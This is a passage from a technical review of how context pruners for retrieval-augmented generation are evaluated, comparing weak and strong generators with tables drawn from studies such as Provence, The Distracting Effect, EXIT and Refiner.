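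Some of the correct answers from insufficient contexts were lucky guesses between two options, such as which of two bands has more members. For others, the model combined the text with its memory. One question asks which role an actress from *Claudine's Return* played in *Married... with Children*. The context lists the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the model has to recall the role from memory. A pruner that deletes one of two necessary facts leaves a generator in the same position. The generator needs to recall only the missing fact, which may be easier than recalling the answer to the whole question.

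### Stronger models without enough context

Joren and colleagues also compared stronger and weaker models on MuSiQue, HotpotQA and FreshQA (a set of questions whose answers can change over time). The table shows each model's accuracy with sufficient and insufficient context.

| Model | MuSiQue, sufficient | MuSiQue, insufficient | HotpotQA, sufficient | HotpotQA, insufficient | FreshQA, sufficient | FreshQA, insufficient |
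|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.4% | 61.4% | 71.9% | 59.5% | 89.1% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.4% | 49.5% | 67.5% | 49.4% | 89.1% | 41.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 40.4% | 66.7% | 38.3% | 73.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 23.3% | 10.1% | 64.1% | 37.9% | 27.5% | 6.9% |

The three stronger models answered far more MuSiQue and FreshQA questions correctly than Gemma did when the context was insufficient. This is much better evidence for the premise than the small differences between the Qwen models. Joren and colleagues believe that knowledge from pretraining explains most of these correct answers. It can't explain all of them, because models failed some questions with no context but answered them correctly with insufficient context.

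The gap between sufficient and insufficient context again depends on how well a model does with sufficient context. On MuSiQue it was 13 points for Gemma and 22 to 34 points for the others, because Gemma did badly even with sufficient context. On HotpotQA, where Gemma did almost as well as the stronger models with sufficient context, its gap was 26 points, compared with 12 for GPT-4o and 18 for Gemini. The case for using a weak generator depends on this pattern, in which the weaker model answers adequately with sufficient context but loses more without it. Claude doesn't fit the pattern, with a gap of 28 points. The comparison is also imperfect because the two columns for each dataset cover different questions, and those with insufficient context may be harder.

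Stronger models had much less of an advantage on the 115 questions with human labels, which Joren and colleagues chose to be difficult. The context was insufficient for 52 of these questions. GPT-4o answered 12 of the 52 correctly, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude and Gemma each answered 5 correctly. The models declined to answer in 50% to 73% of cases.

Unhelpful text can also make a model less likely to decline to answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a summary of the same research, reports that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. If a pruner leaves misleading text behind, a weak generator may well give a confident wrong answer when it would otherwise have declined to answer.

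### Passages that stop a model from using its memory

The main objection to the premise is that a generator may know the answer but not give it, because the text left in its prompt keeps it from using its memory. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, found an extreme case of this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reduced to 4-bit precision. The questions were about well-known subjects, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower and Colin Kaepernick's football team, and each condition had 147 runs.

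| Context | Correct | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 0% |
| Retrieved passages | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| Three true but irrelevant passages | 0% | 100% |

With irrelevant passages, the model answered no questions correctly, although it could answer most of them from memory. Even ordinary retrieval suppressed some answers. For example, the model answered without context that Kaepernick played for the San Francisco 49ers, but with the retrieved passages it output "Not enough information".

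An obvious explanation is that the model was following its instructions. In both conditions with passages, Fasolino told it to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and to say "Not enough information" if the context was inadequate. In the condition without passages, he told it to use its own knowledge. Since the instructions and the passages changed together, the experiment can't show how irrelevant passages would have affected its answers under a more permissive instruction.

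The study is also small, with one model and 37 distinct questions. Its irrelevant passages made it easier for the model to refuse to answer than most pruned text would, because pruned text is usually about the right subject.

The prompt in Lei and Liu's experiments also told the generator to answer from the passages, but to give only the answer and no other words. It offered no way to decline, so it encouraged a guess when the evidence was missing. This wording probably explains some of why many answers survived in their experiments and none did in Fasolino's.

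### How much depends on the instruction

In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) first asked each model multiple-choice questions without context and kept those it answered correctly. They then repeated these questions under several instructions, adding one to four irrelevant documents and including "unknown" as an answer option.

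Even the mildest instruction told the model to combine the given information with its own knowledge. A firmer one told it to trust its own knowledge, and the firmest told it to state what it knew before answering. The table shows how often each model chose "unknown" on PopQA questions.

| Model | Combine both sources | Trust own knowledge | State own knowledge first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
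| GPT-4o | 50.4% | 13.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% | 17.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.1% | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.4% | 23.9% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 80.6% | 41.8% | 4.6% |

Changing the instruction removed nearly all of these refusals, so Fasolino's strict wording probably explains much of the total abstention in his test, but it may not explain all of it. Even when Cheng and colleagues invited the models to use their own knowledge, most still chose "unknown" about half the time or more. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) also found that models given unhelpful documents may refuse questions they can answer.

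A larger memory did little to stop models from choosing "unknown". Under the mildest instruction, Llama's 70-billion-parameter version chose it slightly more often than the 8-billion one, and GPT-4o slightly more often than GPT-4o-mini. The clear exception was o1, which reasons at length before answering. Current models commonly do this too, so they may choose "unknown" less often than most of the models in this 2024 test.

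Models gave wrong answers as well as refusals. With the firmer instructions, most models reached about 80% accuracy, although each had previously answered every question correctly. Some of that drop is probably unrelated to the documents, because a model that guessed a multiple-choice answer correctly the first time can guess wrong the second time.

Jeripity Venkata treats this suppression as a baseline effect of any context, citing Cheng and colleagues for a rate above 60% across six models and three fields of knowledge. However, Cheng and colleagues report that figure only for scientific knowledge. Models recalled common-sense facts much better, with the GPT and Llama models reaching up to 80% accuracy even when given irrelevant text and the mildest instruction.

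Relevant but incomplete text caused the same problem. Cheng and colleagues wrote questions that required one fact from the context and another from memory. For example, if the text says that "Z-man" was born on Earth, a model needs to remember Earth's shape to give the shape of the planet he was born on. On similar questions about invented organisms, Llama 3.1 70B chose "unknown" 23.9% of the time with no context, 62.7% with half the necessary information in the context, and almost never with all of it.

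Cheng and colleagues examined 200 cases where the model had answered correctly without context but failed with the partial context. In 93.5% of them, it relied only on the text and the answer choices, even while writing that the information was insufficient. Some of the correct answers it gave without context were good guesses rather than memories, since it sometimes made reasonable inferences from an organism's name, such as that a "dogcat" resembles dogs and cats.

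### Recalling one fact to find another

A generator may also need its memory to interpret the remaining evidence. If a pruner deletes the sentence naming a book's author but keeps a passage about the author's life, the generator can use the passage only if its memory links that author to the book.

In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested this ability with a variation on the "needle in a haystack" test, in which a model must find one fact inserted in a long, unrelated text. In their hybrid version, the model might have to name the favorite thing of the person who wrote *The Stranger*. The inserted sentence gives Albert Camus's favorite thing without mentioning the book. The text also contains up to three similar sentences about other people, so that the model can't just pick the only sentence about a favorite thing.

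The table shows average scores with three such distractors and an output limit of 64 tokens. In the ordinary test, Mistral, Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters all scored above 98%, even with distractors and a lower output limit.

| Model | Score in the hybrid test |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 98.9% |

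Larger models did much better than smaller ones in one family, but hardly better in the other. Fu and colleagues selected facts that Llama 3.1 8B and a Mistral model could consistently recall without context, so Llama's failures were probably not due to missing knowledge. They did not check the Qwen models this way, and the smaller ones may not have been able to recall every author.

The larger Qwen models sometimes wrote that the text did not contain the answer and then gave the answer. With no distractors, the 72-billion-parameter model scored 64.0% with a 32-token output limit and 94.2% with a 64-token limit. A short limit can therefore make a strong generator appear to have lost the answer, because its output is cut off before the answer appears.

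Improving a model's use of context can make it worse at answering from memory. Fu and colleagues applied STRING, a technique that changes how a model represents distances between words so that it finds facts in long texts more reliably. Accuracy rose when the context contained the answer, but fell when the context was irrelevant and the model had to rely on memory, because it tended to take a wrong answer from the text.

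### Why closed-book accuracy is a poor estimate

A generator's closed-book accuracy can underestimate how often it can still answer after losing the evidence. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every FreshQA question without documents, so its closed-book accuracy was zero, but it answered 41.2% correctly when it had documents that Joren and colleagues' method classed as insufficient. The documents may have supplied partial clues or made the model less likely to decline.

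The figure can also fall far below closed-book accuracy, as in Fasolino's test, where it was zero compared with a closed-book accuracy of 83.7%. Under such a strict instruction, a generator with an excellent memory hides no more of a pruner's mistakes than one with no memory, so the second premise fails. The premise is more plausible when the instruction allows or encourages answers from memory, though the stronger generator may still lose more answers in total. Calculating how pruning affects accuracy therefore requires a recall rate measured with the leftover text in the prompt and the same instruction as the pruning test.

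## The Provence experiments with a weak generator

Chirkova and colleagues tested Provence mainly with Llama-2-7B-chat, but they did not measure how often the model could still answer once the evidence was removed. The experiments are still good evidence about Provence itself. An earlier paper from the same laboratory reports how well Llama-2 could answer without any context, so their reason for choosing Llama-2 can be partly checked.

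### Learning from another model's citations

Provence uses DeBERTa, a language model that encodes text but doesn't write it. *Efficient online text compression for RAG* (Chirkova, Clinchant and colleagues, 2025) gives its size as 300 million parameters, less than a twentieth of the generator's. Because the encoder processes whole passages, it can link a sentence beginning with "He" to the sentence that names the man.

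Training such a model requires many passages with the useful sentences marked. Chirkova and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to mark them. They took 370,000 search queries from MS MARCO, a large collection of queries and web documents, and retrieved five passages of one to ten sentences for each query. They numbered the sentences and told Llama to answer the question using only the passage, citing every sentence it used, or to output "No answer" if the passage contained nothing useful. They then labeled the tokens of cited sentences "keep" and all others "drop".

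Llama cited sentences about 90% of the time. When it answered without citing anything, Chirkova and colleagues discarded the example, because the passage probably did contain relevant information. They also tried asking Llama directly for the sentences that answered the question, which worked about as well or slightly worse.

The labels therefore record which sentences one model cited. If Llama could tell from memory who a passage was about, it might not have cited the sentence that identified the person, and Provence would then have learned to delete such sentences.

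Provence can also keep a passage that doesn't answer the question. For "where does the sweetness of fruit come from", it kept an entire passage on natural sweeteners, and Chirkova and colleagues count this as correct. But the passage covers licorice root, the stevia shrub and a protein in hen eggs, and the only fruit it mentions is the West African katemfe. A generator would have to answer from memory that most fruit is sweet because of its sugars.

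Because the training labels cover whole sentences, Provence usually gives similar probabilities to neighboring tokens within a sentence. When the probabilities differ, it avoids leaving fragments by keeping the whole sentence only if more than half of its tokens pass the threshold.

The version that also reranks passages starts from an existing reranker and learns to prune without losing its ranking ability. For each pair of question and passage, training minimizes

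*L* = −Σₖ log *P*(*y*ₖ) + λ(*s* − *z*)²

Here *y*ₖ is the correct label for token *k*, *P*(*y*ₖ) is the probability the model gives that label, *s* is the original reranker's relevance score for the passage, *z* is the combined model's score, and λ is 0.05. The paper omits the minus sign, evidently by mistake. The first term penalizes wrong pruning decisions, and the second penalizes changes to the ranking scores. The combined model ranked passages about as well as the original reranker.

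### The test and its footnote

The test used seven sets of questions. Four drew their passages from Wikipedia: Natural Questions (2,800 questions), HotpotQA (5,600), PopQA (14,000) and TyDi QA. The other three were BioASQ (3,800 biomedical questions, with passages from the PubMed database), SyllabusQA (1,100 questions about courses) and RGB (200 questions about news).

For each question, Llama-2 received the five highest-ranked passages, either in full or after pruning. RGB came with its own passages instead, three relevant and two irrelevant. Nearly all the pruners had to keep each passage's title, to give the generator the subject of the remaining text.

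SOLAR, a language model with 10.7 billion parameters, judged the answers. The judge and the testing software came from *BERGEN* (Rau, Déjean and colleagues, 2024), which found that SOLAR's verdicts agreed with GPT-4's more closely, on average, than word-matching scores did.

BERGEN's standard prompt tells the generator to extract relevant information from the documents and answer as briefly as possible. It doesn't forbid answering from memory or suggest declining to answer. If Chirkova and colleagues kept this prompt, as their use of BERGEN's recommended settings suggests, Llama-2 was allowed to fill gaps in the pruned text from memory.

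Chirkova and colleagues explain their use of Llama-2 in a footnote. They "chose a 'weaker' generator which relies more on contexts" in order "to create a more challenging setting for context pruners". The footnote doesn't define "weaker" or cite a measurement, but it refers readers to an appendix for results with stronger generators.

### Accuracy and the share of text removed

A pruner can always avoid losing accuracy by deleting very little, so the table gives the share of text removed in parentheses after each accuracy score. Chirkova and colleagues tried several settings for most pruners, and each entry uses the one that came closest to removing 75% of the text. For Provence, this is the version combined with the reranker, at a threshold of 0.5.

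| Pruner | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | PopQA | SyllabusQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full context) | 71.8 | 57.0 | 57.8 | 52.9 |
| Provence | 72.6 (76.0%) | 56.0 (82.4%) | 59.5 (75.8%) | 51.0 (76.5%) |
| DSLR | 67.6 (77.7%) | 52.9 (75.7%) | 57.9 (76.0%) | 40.7 (78.2%) |
| RECOMP, one sentence | 66.2 (77.1%) | 50.1 (75.7%) | 52.3 (74.9%) | 39.1 (71.1%) |
| LongLLMLingua | 61.3 (69.1%) | 52.6 (68.5%) | 49.5 (65.5%) | 42.3 (71.3%) |
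| LLMLingua2 | 59.5 (74.0%) | 47.1 (74.4%) | 42.9 (75.0%) | 37.4 (73.4%) |

Provence did best on all four datasets, and no other pruner came close on Natural Questions or SyllabusQA. On BioASQ, it removed 67.4% of the text and the score fell from 80.7 to 80.3.

The score differences from full context amount to few questions. The 0.8-point gain on Natural Questions is a net gain of about 22 correct answers out of 2,800, and the 1.9-point loss on SyllabusQA is a net loss of about 21 out of 1,100. PopQA improved most clearly, with about 240 more correct answers. Chirkova and colleagues attribute this to the removal of noise, which is plausible because a PopQA question asks for one fact about one subject, and a single sentence can often supply it. DSLR, which did much worse than Provence elsewhere, matched the full-context score on PopQA.

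Smaller differences may be due to chance. On SyllabusQA, Provence scored 49.8 after removing 60.6% of the text but 51.0 after removing 76.5%. On TyDi QA, it scored 70.5 after removing 63.0% and 73.6 after removing 76.2%, almost equal to the full-context score of 73.9. A stricter threshold only deletes more text, so it can't have restored evidence. Either the extra deletions removed harmful noise, or the scores fluctuate by a few points. Chirkova and colleagues give no margins of error. If pruning changed the verdict on 15% of the SyllabusQA answers, the 95% interval for a difference between two scores would be about ±2.3 points.

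The comparison with DSLR is the most useful for understanding why Provence works. DSLR scores each sentence separately against the question and keeps those above a threshold. In this test, it used the same reranker that the combined version of Provence started from. When both removed about 83% of the text on HotpotQA, Provence scored 56.0 and DSLR 50.7. Provence probably did better partly because it sees each sentence's neighbors, but it was also trained specifically to prune, which DSLR's reranker was not.

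LLMLingua2's large losses are harder to interpret. They may occur because it doesn't use the question, but LongLLMLingua uses the question and still lost 10.5 points on Natural Questions. Both can leave broken text, as LLMLingua2 did with the shepherd's pie passage. A weak generator may fail on such text even when it still contains the answer.

Llama-2 could therefore have made token pruners look worse, compared with sentence pruners, than a stronger model would have. LLMLingua2 lost only 1.5 points on Natural Questions when it removed a quarter of the text, but this fits either explanation, because lighter pruning deletes less evidence and also leaves the sentences more readable.

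### Course syllabi and Wikipedia

If memory hides a pruner's mistakes, pruning should lower scores more on SyllabusQA, whose answers few generators will have memorized, than on questions about Wikipedia. Every pruner in the table did lose more points on SyllabusQA than on any of the three Wikipedia sets. RECOMP lost 13.8 points on SyllabusQA and 5.5 to 6.9 on the Wikipedia sets, while DSLR lost 12.2 and at most 4.2, respectively.

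Memory doesn't explain the differences among the Wikipedia datasets, however. In tests by Rau and colleagues, Llama-2-7B answered 51.5% of Natural Questions without context but only 25.7% of PopQA questions. Pruning mistakes should therefore have lowered scores more on PopQA, where the model could answer fewer questions from memory. LLMLingua2 did lose slightly more on PopQA, but RECOMP lost about the same on both datasets, DSLR lost nothing on PopQA, and Provence gained more on PopQA than on Natural Questions.

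Pruners may also make more mistakes on syllabi. Chirkova and colleagues used a version of RECOMP trained on Natural Questions, so its training data resembled the Wikipedia passages but not the syllabi. They also trained a smaller version of Provence only on Natural Questions. Raising its threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered its score by 1.0 point on Natural Questions and by 7.1 points on SyllabusQA, though the share of text removed rose by about 13 points on both datasets.

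The documents also differ in form. The Wikipedia passages had six sentences each, while Chirkova and colleagues cut the syllabi into 100-word pieces. Syllabi contain schedules and lists of grade percentages, which don't divide neatly into sentences, and a pruner could easily separate a date from its exam.

The answers to SyllabusQA questions could make the losses look smaller than they are. A generator can get yes-or-no answers right by chance. Where the reference answer is that there isn't enough information, a generator may be more likely to give that answer when the pruner has left it less text.

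The RGB results suggest the opposite. Llama-2 probably hadn't memorized much of the news in these questions, but Provence raised its score from 93.5 to 96.3 while removing 69.3% of the text. However, each question had three relevant passages, so a pruner could delete the evidence from one and leave it in the other two. The set is also small, so the gain amounts to about six questions.

Testing on material the model hasn't memorized is a sound idea, but these datasets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show how much the model's answers from memory obscured the effects of pruning.

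Chirkova and colleagues also ran one small experiment that needed no generator, so memory could not affect it. They wrote five questions with answers that wouldn't appear in Wikipedia, such as which software library the experiments had used. They inserted each answer, as one or two sentences, at random positions in 100 Wikipedia passages and checked what Provence kept. It usually kept only the inserted sentences. It did worse when the answer was at the very beginning or end of the passage, which they attribute to a shortage of such examples in its training data. The task was easy because a sentence about a software library stands out in an encyclopedia article on another subject.

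### How much Llama-2 needed its context

Chirkova and colleagues report no closed-book scores, so their paper can't show whether Llama-2 needed the context more than other generators did. All four also co-wrote *BERGEN*, which does report them. In the table below, the first number is the closed-book score and the second is the score with five passages, using the same retriever, reranker and judge as the Provence test. The passages differ because Rau and colleagues split Wikipedia into 100-word pieces in *BERGEN*.

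| Generator | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51.5 → 70.1 (+18.6) | 37.2 → 58.9 (+21.7) | 25.7 → 56.0 (+30.3) |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.3 → 74.7 (+25.4) | 37.3 → 64.3 (+27.0) | 27.6 → 60.1 (+32.5) |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 65.9 → 80.3 (+14.4) | 50.1 → 63.7 (+13.6) | 39.2 → 63.1 (+23.9) |

Llama-2 gained more from the passages than SOLAR did on every set, so bad pruning could lower its scores more. This supports the footnote. But Llama-3-8B gained even more. It recalled about as much from memory as Llama-2 and used the passages better, which is the combination a test of pruning needs. On these figures, it would have been the more demanding test, even though it was the stronger generator.

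In a different comparison, Rau and colleagues gave six generators passages known to be relevant. Llama-2-7B gained the most on average across several datasets. The smallest model, with 1.1 billion parameters, gained less than the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2. They conclude that there is no clear relation between a model's size and its gain from retrieval. A small generator therefore does not necessarily need its context more than a large one does.

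Llama-2 was also not very weak on Natural Questions, since it could answer about half of the questions from memory. A pruner that deleted everything might have lowered its score only from 71.8 to around 51.5, a loss of about 20 points. LLMLingua2 lost 12.3 points, about three fifths of that. On PopQA, the same calculation gives a possible loss of 32 points, and LLMLingua2 lost 14.9, less than half. As a share of the possible loss, LLMLingua2 therefore did more damage on Natural Questions, although it lost more points on PopQA. These proportions are rough, because the text left after pruning can raise or lower the number of answers a generator recalls.

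### What the stronger generators can show

The appendix to the Provence paper gives results for Llama-3-8B, SOLAR and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Chirkova and colleagues describe these results as similar to those with Llama-2. They present the results only in a chart, with no table of scores, so readers can't tell whether the losses were the same or differed by a point or two.

Two of the three stronger generators had another role in the research. Llama-3-8B produced the training labels, so Provence learned to keep the sentences that Llama cited, and SOLAR judged its own answers. Neither role necessarily favors the pruned text over the full text, but only Mistral had no such role. All three were also small by current standards. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral*, later ran Provence with 20 generators, including far more capable ones, and found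 an average loss of 2.3 points on a version of Natural Questions.

The appendix supports the claim that Provence works with several generators, but it doesn't test whether a weak generator makes pruning harder. Llama-2 lost little accuracy with Provence on most sets, which left little loss for a stronger generator to reduce. A proper test would also need a pruner that often deletes evidence. LLMLingua2 lowered Llama-2's score on Natural Questions by 12.3 points, and a clearly smaller drop with SOLAR would have supported the footnote. But Chirkova and colleagues ran LLMLingua2 and the other competing pruners only with Llama-2.

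The footnote therefore explains a design choice rather than reporting a finding. The experiments show that Provence preserves Llama-2's accuracy much better than the other pruners at similar compression. The gaps are too large to be due to chance, although Llama-2's trouble with broken text may have widened the gaps between Provence and the token pruners. These results don't establish that Provence rarely deletes evidence, because Llama-2's memory or the removal of noise could have hidden any resulting drop in accuracy.

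### Reasons given in later papers

Later papers on compression give other reasons for their choice of generator. *ECoRAG* (2025) tests its compressor with three models of 8 to 20 billion parameters to see whether it works across different designs and sizes. The three include Flan-UL2 because RECOMP's developers had used it. *ECoRAG* does mention memory, but as a possible explanation for differences between models, since what a model already knows may happen to suit a particular dataset.

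Do and colleagues tested their pruner with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, then added Gemini-3-flash and GPT-5-mini as stronger generators. It remained among the best pruners with both of the stronger generators. They told all the generators that the context might be insufficient but still asked for an answer, so the generators were free to use their memory.

*Clarify, Then Focus* (2026) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with the footnote. Mistral-7B had an exact-match score of 76.22 when given a compressed version of a meeting transcript, compared with 66.95 when given the original. The paper's explanation is that smaller models handle long contexts poorly. If so, a weak generator makes the test easier for a compressor, because shortening the text is enough to improve the generator's answers. This effect was probably smaller in the Provence test, which used five short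 passages rather than a meeting transcript, but it works against Chirkova and colleagues' aim of making the test harder.

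## How pruning changes the accuracy of weak and strong generators

The third premise in the argument for testing pruning with a weak generator is that the accuracy the generator gains when pruning removes noise does not cancel the accuracy it loses when pruning deletes evidence.

### Adding up the gain and the loss

A short formula combines the two effects. It covers only the questions for which the retriever found the evidence. Let

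- *r* be the share of these questions whose evidence survives pruning,
- *a*ₙ the generator's accuracy on the unpruned, noisy text,
- *a*꜀ its accuracy on the cleaner text when the evidence survives, and
- *m* its accuracy when the evidence is gone.

Accuracy after pruning is *ra*꜀ + (1 − *r*)*m*. Subtracting the original accuracy and rearranging gives

change = *r*(*a*꜀ − *a*ₙ) − (1 − *r*)(*a*ₙ − *m*)

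The first term is the gain from removing noise, and the second is the loss from deleting evidence. The value of *m* can differ from closed-book accuracy because the leftover text can help or hinder recall. The formula assumes that, before pruning, the questions that lose their evidence were no harder than the rest.

In this invented example, the pruner keeps the evidence for 70% of the questions:

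| | Weak generator | Strong generator | Weak generator with little to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unpruned text (*a*ₙ) | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Accuracy on clean text (*a*꜀) | 70% | 82% | 62% |
| Accuracy without the evidence (*m*) | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Gain from removing noise | +7.0 | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| Loss from deleting evidence | −12.0 | −9.0 | −12.0 |
| **Change in accuracy** | **−5.0** | **−7.6** | **−10.6** |

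The weak generator in the first column loses more accuracy than the strong one from the deleted evidence but gains much more from the cleaner text, so its net loss is smaller. If clean text raised its accuracy only to 62%, as in the last column, its net loss would be larger. The two losses are equal when *a*꜀ − *a*ₙ is about 4.3 points larger for the weak generator than for the strong one.

The effect of pruning also depends on how often the pruner deletes the evidence. With the numbers in the first two columns, the weak generator loses more accuracy than the strong one only if the pruner deletes the evidence for at least 45% of the questions. If it deletes the evidence for 10%, the weak generator's accuracy rises by 5 points while the strong one's falls by 1.2. Testing with a weak generator could therefore reveal a very bad pruner but miss the occasional mistakes of a good one.

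### What noise costs each generator

In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) measured something close to *a*꜀ − *a*ₙ. They gave seven models questions from Natural Questions, each with the passage containing its answer, then added one irrelevant passage. They graded each irrelevant passage by showing a model only that passage and the question, telling it to decline if the answer wasn't there, and calculating the probability that it would answer anyway. They called a passage a hard distractor if this probability was above 80% and a weak distractor if it was below 20%.

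| Model | Accuracy with the answer passage only | Points lost with a weak distractor | Points lost with a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |

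The models did about equally well with clean text, so their losses are easy to compare. Smaller models lost more, but size mattered most among the smallest models. With a hard distractor, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 4.4 points less than the 3-billion model, while the 70-billion model lost only 0.8 points less than the 8-billion model.

The difference in points lost between the smallest and largest Llama models was 5.2 for hard distractors and 2.2 for weak ones. The 4.3 points in the invented example fall between these figures, so which generator loses more overall could depend on the kind of noise a pruner removes. Pruners probably remove weak distractors more reliably, because hard ones look relevant.

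In one example, the question is which movie has the song "On the Road Again", and the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. A distractor written by a language model describes a common but mistaken belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Given only this passage, the smallest of the three Llama models had a 97% probability of answering, the middle one 31%, and the largest 4%. Falcon-3-3B named the wrong film even when it was also given the passage with the right one.

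As this example shows, a passage can be a hard distractor for one model and a weak one for another. The models in the table were therefore probably tested on different sets of hard distractors, each chosen because it misled that model. If all the models had received the same passages, the smaller ones might have done even worse relative to the larger ones.

The irrelevant passages that a reranker placed near the top were more distracting than those the retriever alone placed there. The Provence test used reranked passages, so much of its irrelevant text was probably of this more distracting kind.

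#### Differences between model families

In *RAGGED*, Hsia, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) gave eight models up to 50 retrieved passages per question. On questions about Wikipedia, GPT-3.5 and two models from Google's FLAN family improved until they had ten or more passages and then leveled off. Four Llama models and Claude Haiku did best with fewer than five and got steadily worse as more were added.

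The FLAN models did poorly without context but well with it, even when the context was noisy. Removing noise would help a "weak" generator like these very little, so using one could make a pruning test harder, as Chirkova and colleagues intended. The Llama models were much more sensitive to noise. Chirkova and colleagues used one of them, but with only five passages.

Size still made a difference within the Llama 2 family. On HotpotQA questions for which the retriever had found all the necessary passages, the 7-billion-parameter model fell below its closed-book score at 25 passages, while the 70-billion-parameter model did so only with more than 50.

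The FLAN models also did best on questions for which the retriever found passages from the right Wikipedia page but none that annotators had marked as containing the answer. With five passages, they averaged 20% on these questions, compared with 10% for GPT-3.5 and 3% to 8% for the others. Hsia and colleagues suggest that the FLAN models were better at using clues in related text. Annotators may also have missed some passages that contained the answer. In either case, a generator with a poor memory can have a fairly high *m*.

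#### Competing text and longer text

Pruning shortens the context and removes distracting text, and either change could help a weak generator. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of competing text at a fixed length. Two small models, Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, received questions from SQuAD with 20 snippets of 50 words, one of which contained the answer. In one condition, the remaining 19 snippets were the highest-ranked results of a keyword search. In the second, low-ranked snippets replaced 15 of those 19.

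The replacement raised Phi-2's exact-match score from 24.5% to 30.5%, a gain of 6.0 points with a 95% interval of 1 to 11. Qwen gained 4.5 points, but its interval included zero. Both models had scored more than 50% with the answer snippet alone, so the replacement recovered only about a fifth of Phi-2's loss and less of Qwen's. The rest of the loss could come from the length of the text or the four high-ranked distractors that remained.

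With snippets of 80 words, Qwen's exact-match score didn't improve. The distractors had lowered it by only 1.5 points in that setting, so there was little to recover. The gain from removing noise therefore depends on how the passages are divided, even for a single model. Repantis and colleagues tested no large models, so their result shows that weak generators can benefit from less competing text, but not whether strong ones benefit less.

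#### Noise for stronger generators

A more capable generator can also gain a lot from compression when the context is noisy enough. *ECoRAG* gave GPT-4o-mini 100 retrieved documents per question. On TriviaQA, the model's exact-match score was 64.8% without documents, 56.2% with all 100 and 65.3% with the compressed version. Compression raised the score by about 9 points, but only to about the level the model reached without documents, so much of the gain may have come from removing text that interfered with the model's memory.

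On Natural Questions, the 100 documents had raised the score from 31.9% to 36.1%, and compression added only 0.4 points. The same generator can therefore gain a lot or a little from removing noise, depending on whether the full context was helping it.

### Conflicting results from EXIT and Refiner

Two studies that ran the same compressors with several generators reached different conclusions about which generators benefit most.

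In *EXIT*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2024) introduced a sentence pruner of the same name. Its 2-billion-parameter language model processes each sentence together with the whole document and estimates whether the sentence helps answer the question. They tested EXIT and five other compressors with Llama 3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The table shows the average change in exact match across Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. CompAct and Refiner are compressors built on 7-billion-parameter models.

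| Compressor | Change with the 8B generator | Change with the 70B generator |
|---|---|---|
| EXIT | +3.5 | +3.7 |
| LongLLMLingua | +0.4 | +1.5 |
| Refiner | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| CompAct | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| RECOMP, abstractive | −0.3 | −1.3 |
| RECOMP, extractive | −3.0 | −3.6 |

Hwang and colleagues write that EXIT's benefits become more pronounced with larger models, but a difference of 0.2 points is too small to show this. The lower half of the table is more relevant to the premise. The three compressors that clearly hurt the larger model hurt the smaller one less, so their mistakes were slightly easier to detect with the stronger generator, even though the prompt instructed both generators not to use prior knowledge.

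With five documents, EXIT raised GPT-4o's score by 1.0 point on HotpotQA and 0.6 on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with about 8 points for the Llama models. With 20 documents, all six compressors lowered GPT-4o's scores on both datasets, by 0.2 to 8.4 points on HotpotQA and 4.4 to 17.0 on 2WikiMultihopQA. GPT-4o had used the longer context well, so shortening it removed more information that the model could use.

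Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) found a much larger difference between generators in *Refiner*. Their compressor copies relevant passages from the retrieved text and groups them under numbered headings, which removed about 89% of the text. The table shows the share of answers that contained the reference answer before and after compression. ARC-Challenge is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

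| Question set | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 55.4 → 59.3 (+3.9) | 54.8 → 59.4 (+4.6) | 64.2 → 59.7 (−4.5) |
| TriviaQA | 67.5 → 68.9 (+1.4) | 71.8 → 70.6 (−1.2) | 74.4 → 69.3 (−5.1) |
| ARC-Challenge | 50.5 → 51.8 (+1.3) | 57.3 → 55.1 (−2.2) | 77.1 → 71.1 (−6.0) |
| HotpotQA | 60.7 → 65.1 (+4.4) | 63.8 → 67.1 (+3.3) | 70.4 → 67.2 (−3.2) |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 57.9 → 61.0 (+3.1) | 58.4 → 61.6 (+3.2) | 67.3 → 63.7 (−3.6) |

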